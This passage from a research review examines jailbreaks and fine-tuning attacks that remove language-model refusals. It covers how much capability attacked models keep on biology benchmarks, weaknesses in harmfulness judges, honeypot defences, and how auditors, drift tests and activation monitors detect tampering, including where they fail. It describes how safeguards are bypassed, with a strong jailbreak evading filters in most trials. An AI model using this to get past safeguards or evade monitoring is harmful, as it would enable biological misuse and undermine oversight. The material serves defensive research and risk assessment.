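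Fine-tuning on harmless data lowered quality by a similar amount, so the harmful content was probably not the main cause. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can also lower quality when the training answers are worse than the model's own, though its team found a way to avoid this. When Dombrowski's team removed refusals by editing the weights directly, answer quality hardly changed.

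### Smaller losses in stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks as a stand-in for harmful biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model to work through the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without a jailbreak and averaged over all 28.

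| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9 → 32.7 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 → 37.5 | 62.0 → 55.0 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
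| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6 → 39.7 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

Almost two thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss came from the cloning benchmark, which seems, judging by the scores, to have only 33 questions. The model lost between 0% and 6% on each of the other four benchmarks.

Nikolić and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit from greater ability in Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. The types of attack may explain part of the difference. Most jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguised the text of the request, and stronger models were better at reading the disguised text. The most damaging attacks in the Nikolić study rewrote the request, and a stronger model can't recover information that a rewrite leaves out.

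Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy more on tasks that need more reasoning. Zhu's team compared each model's accuracy with and without reasoning before it answered. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP-Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP-Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, but it fits the idea that bypassing safeguards does the most damage to the abilities that serious misuse requires.

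Jailbreaks also reduced ability in a preliminary test of agents, in which a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse carried out 30 open-ended biology tasks by using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score with one, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the question benchmarks. Losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% across the nine jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues had adapted the jailbreaks from attacks designed for single questions, and they expect that a more skilled attacker might preserve more ability.

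An attacker can choose a better-than-average jailbreak. The strongest one in the study lowered Opus 4.6's scores on the question benchmarks by only about 2% when the model could reason at length. It also got past Anthropic's filters in 92–100% of trials on the three models those filters protected. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases, developers' structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. They add that risk assessors should discount the danger only after testing the specific model, jailbreak and task. The study covers one company's models and harmless questions, but one strong attack that reduces capability only slightly is enough to support its conclusion.

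### What carries over to fine-tuning

A jailbreak prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The model has to handle the prompt and the problem at once, but its full ability returns when the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning can cause damage that persists in every later conversation, though the attacker can then ask questions without a jailbreak prompt. A model's 7.7% loss under jailbreaks therefore doesn't show how much it would lose under fine-tuning, and remedies such as replay apply only to fine-tuning.

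Greater ability may not protect a model from damage by fine-tuning. The ability to read disguised requests helped the stronger Claude models, but it doesn't prevent fine-tuning from overwriting weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered answer quality less in larger models, but in the ordinary fine-tuning experiments by Riemer and colleagues, larger models lost more ability.

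The same method of measurement applies well here. Researchers can train a model to refuse harmless questions, remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and compare its answers with the original model's. To measure the loss of other abilities, they would also need to test the model on subjects outside the training data and on tasks with many steps.

### When a loss is large enough to matter

Suppose a task requires a score of at least 60 on some test of reasoning. A model that starts at 64 falls to 57.6 after a 10% loss and can no longer do the task. A model that starts at 90 falls to 81 and still can. A loss stops the attacker only if

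loss > 1 − (required score ÷ starting score)

The weaker model can lose about 6% of its score and still be useful for the task, while the stronger one can lose about 33%. TamperBench's fixed limit of 10% would therefore misclassify some attacks on both models. An attack that lowered the weaker model's score by 10% would count as a success, although the model would be useless for the task. An attack that lowered the stronger model's score by 20% would count as a failure, although the remaining score of 72 would be more than enough.

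The Claude results show the same effect with real scores. After an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with long reasoning still beat an unmodified Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. If a harmful task required only Sonnet 4.5's scores, the lost ability would not have stopped the jailbroken Opus 4.6 from doing it. Such losses offer less protection as models improve, unless the losses grow too. The protection lasts longest where models have only slightly more ability than a task requires, as gpt-oss did in debugging protocols.

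A small loss of ability can make even a highly capable model unreliable at long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a project right 99% of the time, and damage lowers that rate by a tenth, to 89.1%. If the project has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of success falls from 82% to 10%. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would do much better, so the damage matters most if it also affects that ability.

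### Compliant but useless answers

Most tests of tampering use a language model to judge harmfulness, and it may give a high score to a reply that complies but wouldn't help anyone. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that made models more willing to answer also tended to make their answers worse.

The choice of judge can change which attacks rank as most successful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three models. Attacks using less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. With a judge that considered how specific and convincing the reply was, they succeeded 2.7% of the time and fell from first place to last. For one model, 31 of the 50 replies examined only translated the request back into English.

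Even a judge designed to avoid this problem can make many mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people labeled only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful, though the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. Some of the attacks generated up to 10,000 replies per request, which gave the judge many chances to err, so its error rate on ordinary replies could be much lower.

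The human labels also measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct. A reply with code that wouldn't run could still be labeled harmful. A damaged model can produce many such replies, as Qwen3-8B may have done after its collapse in TamperBench.

### Training models to give useless answers

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, use this weakness of judges as a defence. Their honeypots are answers that sound harmful but contain no workable help. They compared 1,000 of these with 1,000 genuinely harmful answers:

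| Measure | Harmful answers | Honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a group of automatic judges | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Flagged by a judge told to look for usable help | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Usefulness for harm, rated by people (0–4) | 3.38 | 1.50 |

The group of judges could barely tell the two apart. The more careful judge did better but still flagged over a third of the honeypots.

The defence trains the model to avoid both kinds of answer, but to prefer the honeypot if it fails to refuse. For each harmful request, part of the training minimizes

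L = −log σ(β(s_honeypot − s_harmful − m))

Here s is the average log-probability the model gives to the words of an answer, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β sets how sharply the loss responds, and m is the lead the honeypot should have. With β = 2 and m = 0.5, the loss is about 3.0 if the honeypot trails by 1 and about 0.3 if it leads by 1.

People rated a Qwen model's answers to adaptive prompt attacks as less useful for harm after this training. The average rating fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with one underlying defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with another. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points. The defence aims to make only harmful answers worse, whereas collateral loss affects unrelated abilities.

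A harmfulness score alone can be a misleading measure of a honeypot defence. In one comparison, the strongest preference for honeypots raised the share of attacks that a standard judge counted as successful from 58% to 66%. But the share of those successes that contained usable help fell from 58% to 43%, so the share of all attempts that produced usable help fell from roughly 34% to 29%.

The defence is less promising against tampering. It did not consistently help against an attack that optimized a hidden addition to the prompt using a large set of genuinely harmful answers. That attack left the weights fixed, and an attacker who can also fine-tune them has more ways to reverse the model's preference for useless answers.

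## Detecting an attack from a drop in general ability

A drop in general ability could reveal a fine-tuning attack, even if the model remains capable enough to misuse. But such a drop is weak evidence of an attack, because harmless training often causes one too.

### Who could see the drop

The developer of an open-weight model has no opportunity to check modified copies for a drop in general ability because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, people adapt and share such models without oversight.

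A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can check each model before and after training, but OpenAI is withdrawing from this business. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft is still letting current customers fine-tune two GPT-4o models, according to a company blog post by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*.

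Outside auditors can test published variants, but there are a great many of them. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Of these, 49,982 had valid settings files for adapters, which are small sets of added weights such as LoRA's. Auditors also tend to know little about how a variant was made. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organizations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a published model when its supplier has disclosed only part of the training recipe. Some makers advertise that they removed the refusals from their variants, so auditors can identify those variants without testing general ability.

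### Harmless training can cause a larger drop

Some harmless models lose far more measured ability than a careful attack would remove. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 models with the versions they came from. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, fell from 54.5 to 21.1 on a broad set of tests, after a correction for guessing. Its score on the mathematics questions also halved. A mathematics model probably didn't forget that much mathematics, so part of the fall may come from answers in the wrong format, but a detector based only on scores would still flag the model.

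Ordinary specialization can reduce a model's general ability and weaken its refusals, the two signs of an attack a defender might look for. *CapTrack* (2026) measured the side effects of training on legal material. One form of training made answers less complete, by 0.9% for Qwen models, 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma. Another made Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests and Qwen models 1.1% worse.

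An attack that preserves general ability, which was possible with every model in TamperBench, causes little drop to detect. A collapse trap would make some attacks easy to detect, but most of those would already have failed.

### Most flags would be false alarms

Attacks are probably a small share of the jobs a fine-tuning company runs, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are attacks, and its test flags 6 of the attacks and 99 of the 990 harmless jobs.

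share of flags that are right = 6 ÷ (6 + 99) ≈ 6%

The company would have to investigate 105 customers to find 6 attackers. If the attackers used replay to protect general ability and the test caught only 1 of them, 1 in 100 flagged customers would be an attacker. Picking jobs at random would do equally well, because 1% of all jobs are attacks.

To catch 6 attacks and have half of its flags be right, the test could flag only 6 harmless jobs, a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. If the company flagged only very large drops to reach that rate, it would miss the more careful attackers and still flag harmless models like OpenMath2.

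### Small drops are hard to measure

A test with few questions can't reliably detect a small drop. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the random error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two such scores from separate sets of questions has a standard error of 3.0 points, because both scores contain error. A drop would have to reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For a model that starts at 50%, TamperBench's 10% limit allows a drop of 5 points. The comparison would miss a real drop of that size about 60% of the time.

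Using the same questions before and after training helps a great deal, because many of the errors cancel. What matters then is how many answers changed. If the model lost a share l of the questions and gained a share g, the drop is l − g and

standard error of the drop = √((l + g − (l − g)²) ÷ n)

Suppose the model's answers to 8% of the 560 questions change from right to wrong, and its answers to 3% change from wrong to right. The drop is still 5 points, but its standard error is only 1.4 points, so it is easily significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever practical, since it requires no extra data.

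Asking each question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which a paired difference was 1.7 times its standard error with one answer per question. Averaging the answers from five successive saved versions of the model raised the ratio to 3.5.

A fine-tuning company could therefore measure small drops if it paid for enough answers. But it would also find more of them in harmless jobs, so better measurement alone wouldn't make its flags more accurate.

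### Forgetting that averages hide

A stable average can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some facts while it gains others. Harmon and colleagues looked for this by checking each question separately. One of their models, s1.1, is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a little extra training on worked reasoning. Its score on liberal arts subjects was 78.9 both before and after that training, even though it lost 5.4% of the questions and gained 5.3%.

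Some answers change only because the model is guessing. With k options per question, the share of questions that a model will seem to forget by chance is

(1 − score before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − score after)

Harmon and colleagues subtract the share of questions that would seem forgotten through guessing alone, and the figures for s1.1 are what remained. Their estimate of that share assumes that the model either knows an answer or picks at random, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. On a four-option test where the model scores 50% both times, the share is about 8%. They also tested INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they think further training had hardly changed. It lost and gained only 1.2% of the liberal arts questions, so most of the turnover in s1.1 was probably real.

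Counting changed answers could reveal an attack that left the average score unchanged, but the answers of s1.1, a harmless model, changed too. The count shows only that training altered the model, which a company offering fine-tuning already knows, and not whether the training was an attack.

The way a tester asks questions can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. When Harmon and colleagues questioned coding models in a chat format, the models often wrapped their answers in code. The grading software couldn't find those answers, so the models seemed to have forgotten a lot. Much of this apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

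### Audits that look for harm

No published study seems to have measured how well a drop in general ability distinguishes attacks from harmless fine-tuning. A direct test would need many harmful and harmless fine-tuning jobs of similar size and subject, and would report how many of each were flagged because of a drop.

The closest work on fine-tuning services looks for harmful behaviour rather than a drop in general ability. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model tools for investigating a fine-tuning job and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight attacks and five harmless jobs, all run on GPT models through OpenAI's service, 20 times each. The attacks were hard to spot because their training data had passed ordinary content filters. The table shows the share of attack audits that caught the attack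 when the risk-score threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, questions to both models and the standard test | 35.6% |
| The data, questions to both models and a test adapted to the job | 47.7% |
| All the tools | 56.2% |

The standard test did poorly because some attacked models comply only when a request has a special form. The auditor could often work out that form from the training data and adapt the test to it. None of the tools measured general ability. In principle, a drop in ability could help detect such attacks, since a tester can measure it without knowing the special form. Nobody has checked whether adding a test of general ability would improve on 56.2%.

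In the invented company with 10 attacks among 1,000 jobs, an auditor with all the tools would catch between 5 and 6 attacks and flag about 10 harmless jobs, so over a third of its flags would be right. This estimate depends on a 1% false-alarm rate, which comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Real customers' jobs vary much more. Egler and colleagues also had a second agent review ten separate audits before giving a score, and it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. No false alarms in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, or about 30 false alarms at the invented company.

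The auditor also gave high scores to some harmless fine-tuning jobs, and occasionally those scores were justified. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent.

That kind of false alarm is still useful to the company, because a model that has stopped refusing is a hazard whatever the customer intended, and the company may want to fix it or withhold it. By contrast, a model that has become worse at history is mostly the customer's concern.

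### Measuring changes in behaviour

Measured changes in harmful behaviour are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 saved versions of models fine-tuned from two base models. Safety scores varied, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and the amount of randomness used in generating answers.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to check that the method found no difference. He then fine-tuned two models with 8–9 billion parameters on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and used models trained only on correct advice as a control. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, and harmful advice caused much larger shifts than correct advice did. These larger shifts appeared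 mainly in self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests, so a single score averaged over all the questions would have missed them.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than the control's until more than three quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan therefore recommends testing a model both ways.

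### Looking inside the model

Anyone who holds the weights can also compare the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used this comparison to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful subject makes a model misbehave more widely. The paper trained four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. The detector missed 6.2% of the saved versions in which more than 6% of answers were misaligned and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the others.

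The same experiments help explain why a drop in general ability is a poor way to detect an attack. In the Llama and Qwen models, harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did, respectively, so the size of the change separated the two poorly. The detector in those experiments also used the direction of the change, which a drop in a general score does not measure.

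In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) reports that a similar comparison perfectly separated clean models from models whose training data was 1% harmful, with a false-alarm rate below 2.5%. Harmless training on legal text gave no signal. The main tests used one model with 0.5 billion parameters and one kind of harm, bad medical advice, and the method was less accurate on one of the three other models. Even if the method caught all 10 attacks at the invented company, a 2.5% false-alarm rate would produce about 25 false alarms.

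An auditor of published models can use some of these methods when the original weights are public. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights and needs no training data. Someone who can only send questions to a hosted model has a harder task. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied whether customers could tell when a company had secretly swapped the model they were paying for. Classifiers that read a model's text had earlier told different models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than chance when the substitute was the same model stored at lower numerical precision. An attack that changes a model's ordinary answers very little may be just as hard to notice from outside.

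These detectors mostly look for harmful behaviour, so they may miss an attack that teaches hazardous knowledge through plain technical text. A rise in the model's WMDP-Bio score would be a more direct sign of such an attack, but a biologist's legitimate fine-tuning could also raise the score. Teaching a model new knowledge also takes the most training, so a drop in general ability might be more informative for detecting these attacks than for detecting refusal removal. Testing this would require comparing such attacks with equally long training on harmless biology.
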